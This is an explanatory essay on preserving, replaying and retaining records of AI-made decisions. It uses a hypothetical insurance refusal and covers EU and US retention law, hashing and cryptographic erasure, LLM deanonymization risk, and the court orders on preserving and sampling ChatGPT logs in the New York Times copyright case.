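All these checks require the weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a model whose provider keeps the weights private, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. While the provider still offers such a model, the insurer or a court can send the March request again and see whether the answer is similar, but they can't do this after the provider retires it. The retirement notice periods that Anthropic and OpenAI promise are both shorter than the eight months between the refusal and the appeal. A dated version name identifies the model the reviewer needs, but the reviewer can query that model only if somebody is still running it.

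Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, dates the announcement to 4 November and quotes the company's explanation that it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with their number. Storing one set of weights, by contrast, costs very little. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process.

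In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but points out that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if the company shuts down. This is a reasonable worry, because AI companies are young and an insurance dispute can last for years.

To replay an output, someone also has to keep software that can run the preserved weights. For a rented model, the most practical arrangement may be a contract that requires the provider to replay disputed decisions and give the court only the scores. The court would then have to trust the provider, which has no stake in the dispute over water damage but might not want to reveal that it had served a quantised model without disclosing it. Alternatively, an expert appointed by the court could run the test on the provider's machines. An insurer that uses an open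 model can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy.

### Agents and the things they looked up

To replay an agent's work, a reviewer also needs the recorded tool responses. Suppose that on 10 March the claims assistant searched a database for a plumber's report and found none, and the plumber filed the report on 12 March. If a reviewer let the assistant search again in November, it would find the report and perhaps approve the claim, and the replay would wrongly suggest a fault in the model. A weather site or a builder's price list could also have changed. Some tools must not run twice, because the second run would send another letter or make another payment.

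The reviewer should therefore disconnect the tools and supply the stored responses. This is easy with Token-DiFR, where the reviewer feeds the whole transcript into the model, including the tool responses, and scores only the tokens that the model wrote. Letting the agent run freely is harder, because it may make a request that it did not make in March. There would be no stored response to that request, so the run would no longer be a replay from that point.

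An agent usually calls the model many times, and each call includes most of what came before. If the agent takes 30 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs add up to 465,000 tokens, or about 1.9 MB. Storing each new piece once and listing which pieces went into each call takes little more than 120 kB. The list matters because agent software often drops or shortens old material to save space, and the reviewer needs to know what each call still included.

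A replay cannot show that the stored responses are genuine. If the insurer had replaced the database's answer with "no report found" before the model read it, the replay would still match the original output token for token. The reviewer would need the database owner's log to discover the change.

### Replaying every letter or a random part

A replay takes less computing time than the original run because the model can read a finished text all at once but has to write one token at a time. Estimates of the speedup vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues say a model often reads three to five times as many tokens per second as it writes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on computers that the organisers did not control, reports that TOPLOC checks are up to 100 times faster than writing the answers.

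The insurer would save less than such figures suggest, since its assistant reads 2,000 tokens for every 500 it writes. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the original run costs as much as reading 2,000 + 5 × 500 = 4,500 tokens. The replay only reads the 2,000 + 500 = 2,500 tokens, so it costs 56% as much as the original run.

| Cost of writing a token, compared with reading one | Extra computing to replay every letter | Extra computing to replay a random 1% |
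|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 71% | 0.7% |
| 5 times | 56% | 0.6% |
| 100 times | 5% | 0.05% |

A random 1% of the letters is enough to detect any change that affects all of them, because that sample contains 500,000 output tokens and even subtle changes usually show up within 10,000. *INTELLECT-2* also relies on random checks to keep the computers' owners honest. The owners don't know which answers the organisers will check, and they lose their reward if a check fails.

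Changes that affect only a few letters are harder to find. Suppose the insurer used a 4-bit model for one letter in a hundred. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these, too few to change the average score much, so the reviewer would have to score each letter separately. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unaffected letters, the reviewer would catch most of the ten but also flag about ten unaffected ones. Stored activation fingerprints could probably separate the two groups. If the change is rarer, the sample may not contain any affected letters.

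The claimant does not have to rely on the sample, because the insurer could afford to replay every appealed decision. Replaying the 2,500 tokens of her refusal would cost one cent at $4 per million tokens.

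## How long records are kept, and what that costs in privacy

The insurer can replay the water-damage refusal in November only if it still has the March record. The claimant appealed after eight months, but the European Union's minimum period for keeping AI logs is six months. The insurer can't keep everything forever, because the record contains what she wrote about her home, her money and perhaps her health, and European privacy law requires companies to delete such data once they no longer need it.

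### The European rules on logs and explanations

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people notice risks and monitor the systems in use.

The act puts duties on both providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. An insurer that builds an assistant around a rented model and runs it under its own name could be both. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the six-month minimum, and financial institutions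 keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

An insurer that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted the log of the March refusal on 10 September, two months before the appeal. A regulator could object that six months does not suit a system whose decisions people contest later than that. But neither article gives a longer figure, so an operator might learn that its period was too short only after deleting the logs.

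The act is even less specific about what the logs must contain. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. None of the three articles requires anyone to keep the full prompt, the full answer or the reason given, so for other systems a log showing only that version 7 ran at 10:04 without an error might be enough.

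*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a much stricter reading. It argues that where people and AI work together, even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures arise from how people delegate, supervise and correct. For the refusal, this might mean recording how the employee who approved it checked it. That is good advice, but it reads a lot into Article 12, which doesn't mention outputs for most systems.

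The European Commission's *Article 86* applies when a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers herself harmed by the decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require the deployer to keep the explanation it gives, or to write it when the decision is made, so one written later might be enough.

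The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the duties on logs to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in service by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

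Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still shows August 2026 as the general start date. The right to an explanation therefore seems to apply already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that the right doesn't yet cover any system.

These articles probably don't help the water-damage claimant anyway. The act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not decisions to refuse home insurance claims.

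The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order the companies it supervises to retain any data it needs to assess compliance. Such an order can't recover data that a company has already deleted. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, so if a company deletes its logs after six months, the Office could have four and a half years left to punish a breach but lack the logs to prove it.

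### Credit and insurance files

Older rules for particular industries are often stricter. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep a consumer's credit application for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. They must also keep other recorded information they used in evaluating the application, and copies of the written notice and the specific reasons for a refusal. A lender that learns an agency is investigating it must keep the file until the case ends.

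Two official comments on this rule were written with simpler software in mind. Under one, a lender needs no paper copy of a notice if its computer can regenerate the information promptly. That works for a template and a reason code, but a language model rewriting the letter may word it differently or give another reason. Under the other, a lender whose computer decides mechanically, using only the items entered from the application, may keep just those items. A language model's decision also depends on its instructions and the documents supplied to it. Those instructions and documents could well count as "recorded information used in evaluating the application", but the rule doesn't mention prompts or model versions.

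The *Market Conduct Record Retention and Production Model Regulation* (2004), from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, binds insurers only in states that adopt it. It requires an insurer to keep each claim file for the year in which the claim closes plus three more, in enough detail for an examiner to reconstruct the events and their dates. The file includes correspondence, notes, work papers and any claim manuals needed to review the claim. A system prompt that sets out how the assistant should treat slow leaks serves the same purpose as a claim manual, so an examiner could reasonably ask for it.

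The model regulation also requires insurers to store computer records so that nobody can alter them after the first transfer. If another company keeps a required record, a written agreement must set out its responsibility. *Section 2695.3* of the California Code of Regulations requires insurers to keep files for the current year and the previous four, with the dates on which the insurer received, processed and sent each important document.

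The table applies each period to a claim that closed with the refusal on 10 March 2026, as if all the rules covered it.

| Rule | What the operator must keep | Earliest deletion | Most decisions on file, at 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, minimum | Logs | 10 September 2026 | 18 million |
| US credit rule | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 10 April 2028 | 76 million |
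| NAIC model | Claim file | End of 2029 | 146 million |
| California | Claim file | End of 2030 | 183 million |

Cloud storage for the text costs a few dollars a month more or less between the first row and the last. The main drawback of the longer periods is that, at any moment, a thief or a curious employee could find private information about ten times as many people in the store.

### The duty to delete

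The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead limits how long personal data can be kept. Under Article 5, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. This principle, called storage limitation, sets no fixed period, so the insurer has to choose one and be able to defend it. People can also demand erasure under Article 17, for example when the organisation no longer needs their data.

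If the claimant had asked in June for her record to be deleted, the insurer could probably have refused. Article 17 of the GDPR makes exceptions for data that an organisation needs to comply with a legal duty or to establish, pursue or defend legal claims. The AI Act and the GDPR therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a legal duty to keep logs for six months is a reason to refuse erasure during that time.

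Retention periods are hardest to set for records that no law specifically mentions. The letter and the evidence behind a refusal could clearly be needed in a lawsuit, but it is much less clear that the insurer needs the reasoning trace of an approved claim three years after paying it. A sensible schedule would probably keep the refusal records until the time limit for suing has passed, and delete traces and token probabilities for undisputed approvals after a few months. The insurer would have to draw its random samples before deleting these records, or its error rate would leave out those approvals.

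The GDPR can also help the claimant preserve evidence. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data. Under Article 18, if the insurer no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim, she can require the insurer to keep it and restrict its other uses. To use that right in time, she has to know that the record exists and when the insurer will delete it. The insurer could print the deletion date on the refusal letter.

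### Relying on the provider's copy

When an insurer rents its model, the provider may keep a copy of each request, but only for a short time. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted the logs it kept to detect misuse of its programming interface after 30 days. A request from 10 March would normally have been deleted by 9 April, seven months before the appeal. Periods for consumer products varied widely. Google's Gemini app deleted a user's activity after 18 months by default. Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed it to use the chats for training, and for 30 days otherwise. Providers can change these periods at any time.

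Business customers often ask for less retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers of its programming interface that it will not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Programmers can normally have a response stored by setting "store" to true, but according to OpenAI's developer documentation, the service treats the setting as false under zero retention regardless. If the insurer's privacy team signed up for zero retention in February, the claims software could still be setting "store" to true in March, but OpenAI would not store the responses.

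Even with "zero" retention, some functions may still store what OpenAI calls application state, meaning data that a feature needs to work. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customers' content out of the misuse logs, except for some images and files in rare cases, but leaves the platform's other features available. An insurer therefore can't count on OpenAI still having a request from March, and it shouldn't promise its customers that nothing remains there until it has checked each function it uses.

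Providers also disagree about how little they can safely keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic diverged on this in August 2026. One side argues that logs are essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI is previewing a system, Private Safety Processing, that it says can strengthen safeguards across requests and is compatible with zero retention. The system is designed for eligible business and interface customers. Free, Plus, Go and Pro accounts keep their existing settings.

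Even a provider that keeps everything has only the prompt and the model's reply. It doesn't have the letter as edited by the insurer's software, or the name of the employee who approved it. A court can order a provider to stop deleting records, as happened with ChatGPT, but the order can't recover what has already been deleted. The insurer should therefore keep its own record. If it does, zero retention at the provider doesn't weaken the evidence, and there is one fewer copy to protect.

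### Who is exposed, and to whom

Freezing preserves whatever people typed. Someone reporting a burst pipe may mention that she was in hospital at the time, or that the neighbour upstairs drinks. The insurer needs neither fact, and the neighbour doesn't know the record exists. Software can leave unneeded fields out of a form, but it can't reliably tell which sentences of a free-text statement will matter in a dispute. If the insurer removes unneeded details before giving the statement to the model, the record holds less personal information but still includes everything the model was given. Removing them afterwards makes the record of the model's input incomplete.

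Sampling for human review exposes fewer people, but reviewers see each person's full file. If reviewers read 1,000 files a day, a customer about whom the assistant makes five decisions a year has a 4.9% chance that a reviewer will read at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵). The exposure is also uneven. If the insurer reviews every large refusal, a stranger will read the file of everyone who is refused a large claim. The system can block copying and log which files reviewers open, but they still have to read a file to judge the decision.

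Mirroring increases the number of places where data can leak. Suppose each place has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year. With readable copies in three places, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%. If the two outside holders have only encrypted copies and a notary holds the keys, a thief must break into both a holder and the notary to read anything. At the same 1% rate, the chance of both break-ins in one year is 1 in 10,000 for each outside holder, if the break-ins are independent. The risk would be much higher if one contractor had passwords to both.

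Each copy also has to be deleted. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, so the insurer needs a list of who holds copies and proof that each holder deleted theirs. Nobody can delete a hash from a public blockchain, and whether that matters depends on what someone could learn from it.

### Guessing what a hash stands for

A hash hides a text only if the text is hard to guess, since anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the original hash. A date of birth within the last hundred years has about 36,500 possible values, and a laptop can hash all of them in less than a second to find the one that matches.

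A 500-token letter in the model's own words is hard to guess, but a standard letter is not. Imagine that the insurer mirrors a separate hash of each letter, so that claimants can check their copies. Somebody who knows the claimant's name and address, and has received a similar letter, wants to find out whether and why the insurer refused her claim. The unknown parts are the date (365 possibilities), one of 40 standard reasons and a six-digit claim number:

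365 × 40 × 1,000,000 = 14.6 billion possible letters

A computer trying a million letters a second would get through them all in about four hours. A match would reveal both the refusal and the reason.

Hashes of documents can also reveal information. If the insurer publishes its policy wording, anyone can hash each clause and compare the results with the hashes of retrieved clauses listed in a decision record. The matches show which clauses applied. This is harmless if the clause concerns water damage, but not if it concerns treatment for addiction.

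As a remedy, the insurer can add a secret random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing it, as in a cryptographic commitment. A 16-byte salt has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all is infeasible. Storing a new salt for every letter takes up 1.6 MB a day. The insurer prints the salt on the letter and keeps a copy, so the claimant can still prove that her letter matches the mirrored hash.

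The outside holder must not receive the salt, because anyone who has both the salt and the hash of a letter can test guesses about that letter. Many websites do store salts next to the hashes of their users' passwords, but those salts only stop a thief from testing one guess against every account at once.

A keyed hash uses one secret key for many records instead of a separate salt for each. This is simpler to run, but a reviewer needs the key to check even one letter, and can then use it to test guesses about all the others. Separate salts suit evidence better because the insurer can disclose the salt for one record at a time.

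Salting prevents the insurer from storing each shared document once under its hash, because the same document would get a different hash in every record. The insurer can avoid this by using unsalted hashes inside its own store and sending out only a salted hash of each complete record.

### Destroying keys instead of records

Records are hard to delete from storage designed to preserve them. Write-once disks prevent a record from being erased before its retention date, archive files combine one claimant's records with those of 999 others, and mirrors may be slow to delete their copies. Cryptographic erasure avoids all three problems. The insurer encrypts each record under its own key and later destroys the key, which makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable at once. The hash chain also stays intact if it runs over small records that contain only a hash of the text.

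The Agent Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from the batch key and the event's identifier. This suits selective disclosure, in which the insurer opens only the disputed record, but it can prevent erasure. Deleting an event's key does not make its record unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the deleted key from the identifier in the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore state that erasure requires destroying or re-wrapping the batch's key material. To erase one decision from a batch of 100, the insurer would first have to encrypt the other 99 again under new keys so that they stay readable. It would also have to replace the master secret, which every other batch depends on, because the software can use that secret to calculate the batch key again.

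Independent random keys avoid the problem. At 32 bytes each, they take 3.2 MB a day, or about 1.2 GB a year, and deleting one key affects only one decision. However, the insurer has to back up the key store, because losing it would destroy all the evidence. If it keeps those backups for 30 days, a "deleted" record remains readable for up to that long. Cryptographic erasure also doesn't remove copies that somebody has already decrypted.

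The flight recorder's log also keeps a hash of each event's readable text, which reviewers use to check the text after decrypting it. That hash remains after the key is destroyed. If the text was short and predictable, someone could still recover it by guessing, so the recorder should add a salt to the text before hashing it and destroy the salt along with the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether their method satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the operator keeps data, and on whether the remaining details, such as times and tool names, can be linked to a person.

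An insurer that can destroy keys can also destroy evidence against itself. The log would still look intact, with every hash in place, but nobody could read the refusal. One safeguard would be to require a second party, such as the notary, to approve each destruction, and to log the date and the legal ground. If a claimant has appealed, the notary should withhold approval.

### Text without names

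De-identification means removing or masking details that show whom a record is about. It lets reviewers and researchers read many decisions with less intrusion, and it works fairly well for names and account numbers. But the events described in a claim may still identify the person. For example, only one household on a street may have had a ceiling fall in on 2 March while the owner was in hospital.

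Language models have made it much easier to identify people from anonymised records. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave interviews to widely available models that could search the web. For six of 24 scientists' interviews, the models found the specific published work that the scientist had described, which revealed its authors and in some cases pointed to a single person. The selection was small and favoured identification, because scientists publish their work under their names. A claim about a burst pipe has no matching journal article, but the claimant may well have posted a photograph of the pipe.

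A larger experiment, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), tested a method for linking pseudonymous online profiles that belong to the same person. At best, the method found 68% of the true links, and 90% of the links it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy. For 1,000 people, that would mean 680 correct identifications and about 76 wrong ones with the new method. An online profile usually contains much more text than one insurance claim, so the rate for claims could be lower. But a claims file contains dates, places and amounts, and the person searching may be a neighbour who already knows some of the details.

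Masking also weakens the evidence. A masked record has a different hash from the original, so a reviewer can't check it against the log, and a replay with masked input doesn't repeat the original request. The insurer can solve the first problem by giving each part of the record its own salt and hash and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. It can then reveal the reason and the policy clause while supplying only the hashes of the name and address. For ten parts, the salts and hashes take less than half a kilobyte. This works for separate fields, but not for a name in the middle of a sentence.

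### Demands from elsewhere

Once a record exists, people other than auditors may demand it. Two American cases from early 2026 involved chatbot conversations, though neither concerned an audit record.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman facing fraud charges used Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defences. Federal agents found the resulting documents when they searched his home. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use them, because neither the privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work applied. Claude is not a lawyer, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities.

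In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a Delaware business dispute, the South Korean games company Krafton had bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* and owed the sellers up to $250 million more if sales were good. Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid the payment. The court ruled against Krafton in March 2026 and included the chatbot's advice in its account of how the company had taken control of the studio. The conversation was good evidence against a powerful party, and the claimant hopes to get the same kind of evidence from the insurer.

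The insurer's store could serve the same purposes. Police investigating a fire might ask for everything a homeowner told the claims assistant, and a husband in a divorce might want his wife's claims for jewellery. The GDPR restricts new uses of old data, but it does not stop courts from ordering disclosure. Separate keys limit what the insurer has to open, unless a court demands the key to a whole batch or the master secret. Only deleting a record fully protects it from disclosure, so the deletion date matters as much as the encryption. The date should leave time for the claimant's appeal, and the insurer should set it before anyone knows which records will prove embarrassing.

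## The court orders to preserve and sample ChatGPT conversations

In the United States, a company that knows its records may matter in a lawsuit must suspend routine deletion, even if its deletion schedule is sensible. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. The largest public dispute over AI records is partly about whether OpenAI suspended deletion for ChatGPT.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles. Other publishers, including the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting, brought similar cases, which a federal court in Manhattan handles together. The publishers want to show how often ChatGPT passes their work on to users. ChatGPT can repeat text that the model learned in training, which the parties call regurgitation, or fetch an article from the web while answering, which they call grounding. OpenAI relies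 on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It argues that its models turn the articles into something new and do not replace them.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides the disputes over evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein can overturn her orders only if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law.

### The order to stop deleting

The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 to remind it to preserve ChatGPT's output. A year later, the publishers asked the court to order preservation. OpenAI replied that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. On 22 January 2025, Judge Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

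By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May, the judge issued an *Order* (Wang, 2025) telling OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

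Judge Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI told its customers that the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or users of its programming interface who had zero-retention agreements. In October, Judge Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve conversations as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, and to continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

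The order came more than 16 months after the Times sued. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that after the lawsuit began, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations that users had deleted or had held with saving switched off (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also allege that it destroyed nearly all the logs from its programming interface. The share of conversations lost is redacted in the public version of the motion.

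The content of the lost chats matters as much as their number, because people don't delete chats at random. Someone who used ChatGPT to read an article behind a paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation than someone who asked for a recipe. If so, copying is underrepresented in the surviving logs. But people who delete many chats may equally have been discussing their health, in which case copying is slightly overrepresented.

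From the day the Times sued, OpenAI could have kept a random one in a thousand of the chats due for deletion, encrypted and stored separately, and deleted the rest. If two billion chats were due for deletion, that would have preserved two million, enough to estimate how the deleted chats differed from the others. Instead, the order stopped all the deletions it covered for four and a half months. The publishers had asked to sample conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. If the sample they eventually received covers the same months, it includes none of the chats that people wrote and deleted in the summer of 2025 and that OpenAI had to keep.

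### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In a December court filing, OpenAI (2025) explains that it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term storage. After that, it can search them only by a few details, such as the date. To find every conversation that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. Both sides therefore agreed to use a sample.

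The publishers and OpenAI disagreed about the size of the sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. The publishers asked the judge for 120 million, but eventually accepted 20 million as a first step. In August they sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations they had chosen from metadata the company supplied.

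Reports disagree about what share of OpenAI's logs the sample represents. Lee (2026), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, puts it at 0.5%, which would mean that OpenAI held four billion logs. The court put the total at "tens of billions" and the sample at less than 0.05%. The court's figures are consistent if OpenAI held more than 40 billion logs, so Lee's 0.5% probably has a misplaced decimal point.

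The publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would contain the publishers' text. These rates give the following expected numbers of matches, with 95% margins for random error.

| Share with the publishers' text | In 20 million conversations | In 120 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 200 (±14%) | 1,200 (±6%) |
| 0.006% | 1,200 (±6%) | 7,200 (±2%) |

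So 20 million conversations are enough to estimate the overall rate, and six times as many would have narrowed the margin of error by a factor of only about 2.4. The smaller sample is much less useful for detailed questions. At the lower rate, 200 matches over 24 months come to about eight a month for all the publishers together, which would make it hard to tell whether one newspaper's text appeared less often after OpenAI changed its software.

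An estimated 0.001% to 0.006% of the 40 billion conversations contain the publishers' text. OpenAI can use this estimate to say that over 99.99% of conversations contain none of it, and the publishers can say that between 400,000 and 2.4 million do.

### Search matches or the whole sample

In October 2025 the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to handing over the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI refused, and on 30 October it filed a counterproposal. It would look for agreed search terms and for n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words that also appear in the publishers' articles, and produce only the conversations that matched. For the rest, it would supply labels from classifiers, programs that sort conversations by topic or purpose. The publishers say OpenAI went back on an agreement to produce all 20 million. OpenAI says there was no such agreement and that the parties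 had settled only which conversations it would retrieve and search.

| Question | Search matches and labels | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT repeat passages from certain articles? | Yes, where the search finds them | Yes |
| How often did it do so? | Yes, if the search misses few cases | Yes |
| How often did it give the news in other words? | Only as well as the labels show it | Yes, though people or software must look for it |
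| What else do people use ChatGPT for? | Only in the categories that the classifiers use | Yes |

The filtered set can be used to calculate a match rate, because the search covered a known total of 20 million conversations. But nobody outside OpenAI could find out what the search had missed. If ChatGPT summarised an investigation in fresh words, an n-gram search would not find the summary, even though someone who read it might no longer need the article.

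The conversations without the publishers' text also matter to OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for things that have nothing to do with newspapers. To test that claim, the publishers need to see ordinary conversations, since those that match their text are by definition unusual. This question has since become more important. CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that the publishers' September 2026 filing quotes OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as calling its products "largely substitutive" for publishers.

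OpenAI (2025) reasonably points out in its November 2025 objection that the publishers had originally requested only logs related to their own content. It also notes in the December filing that the judge herself had told the parties to use classifiers for the API logs to protect privacy.

A possible compromise was to read a random sample of 10,000 conversations in full. This would show the share of any common use to within one percentage point, which would test the classifiers while exposing far fewer people. But the publishers needed millions of conversations to find rare failures of the search. If the search missed one relevant conversation in every 100,000, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 10% chance of including one.

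### The orders to hand over the sample

In an order dated 7 November 2025 and entered on 10 November, Judge Wang required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations by 14 November or within seven days of finishing de-identification. She pointed to a case in which music publishers had obtained a full sample of five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the court in that case had never weighed the users' privacy. In a letter opposing the request, News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext.

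She refused in early December. She found that logs containing copied text were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that logs of other activity were relevant to OpenAI's defences. According to The National Law Review, she reasoned that three safeguards protected privacy sufficiently: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the material. She also ordered OpenAI to give the same sample to authors who were suing it, but suspended that order while OpenAI objected.

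The reduction helps people whose chats are outside the sample, but heavy users are more likely to have at least one chat in it. If every conversation had a 0.05% chance of selection, a person with 1,000 stored conversations would have a 39% chance that at least one was in the sample (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). The protective order limits what lawyers and experts can do with a conversation, but does not stop them from reading it.

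OpenAI told the court that its de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not private matters such as medical details, trading strategies or confidential program code. It cited AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 people, from which two Times reporters identified one user. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because the court had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's conversations with OpenAI's models.

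On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld the orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 decision in which an appeals court blocked the unfiltered disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls. Judge Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also said OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

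That reasoning helps anyone who wants evidence from an operator, including the water-damage claimant. It is less reassuring for other policyholders, who also gave their statements to the insurer voluntarily but have no part in her dispute.

### How masking can remove the evidence

OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the sample, which it delivered on 15 December 2025. At a hearing on 15 January, Judge Wang referred to 15.4 million logs, which would mean an average of over 1,200 redactions per log. She called the data "unusable". OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust". It supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

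News Plaintiffs allege that the second version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search. A web address can be the clearest sign that ChatGPT fetched an article. Names also matter to a text search, since news is full of them. Suppose an article contains this invented sentence:

"Mayor Ellen Ruiz told reporters in Albany on Tuesday that the bridge would close."

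If ChatGPT repeated it exactly, a careful privacy tool might leave this:

"NAME told reporters in PLACE on DATE that the bridge would close."

The original shares 14 consecutive words with the article, but the masked version shares at most five. A search for shared runs of eight words would find the copying in the original but miss it in the masked version. The tool worked correctly but hid the copying, so more masking could make ChatGPT look more innocent, even if nobody intended it.

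One remedy is to search the original text under an independent expert's supervision and mask the conversations afterwards. The publishers would then receive each masked conversation with the name of the matching article and the length of the longest match. They could also mask their articles with the same tool before comparing, but an AI tool may treat the same name differently in different contexts.

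### The motion for sanctions

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from regurgitating protected books and news articles, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding on sanctions. The additional logs can show what ChatGPT produced without the filter, but the later part of the 20 million sample presumably can't. According to the publishers, however, the additional logs contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

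The publishers filed their main motion for sanctions on 9 July. It relies heavily on testimony from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee whom Judge Wang had ordered to testify a second time after finding his first session inadequate. Much of that testimony is missing from the public court papers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so outsiders can't check some of the most serious allegations.

OpenAI allegedly kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and took no steps to comply. Judge Wang said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied, but the papers don't show that she has decided it. If OpenAI had logged the date, the reason and a hash for every deletion, the dispute would be much easier to settle.

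The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced over a million conversations, or 5% of the sample, because the originals no longer existed, and another 731,402 because of what OpenAI called a processing error. Those figures add up to about 1.7 million, or just under 9%, but elsewhere in the motion the publishers put the total at more than two million, or 10%. Their expert concluded that the replacements had skewed the sample, and the publishers claim in the motion that it now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT used material from the web.

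The effect of the replacements depends on what the deleted conversations contained. If the deleted 5% were like the rest, the replacements did not bias the sample. If they were ten times as likely as the rest to contain the publishers' text, the true rate would be 45% higher than the rate in the sample (0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45). Choosing the original list gave the publishers little protection once OpenAI was choosing the substitutes. The publishers could have drawn a reserve list at random in August, and OpenAI could have copied every listed conversation to a separate store the same day.

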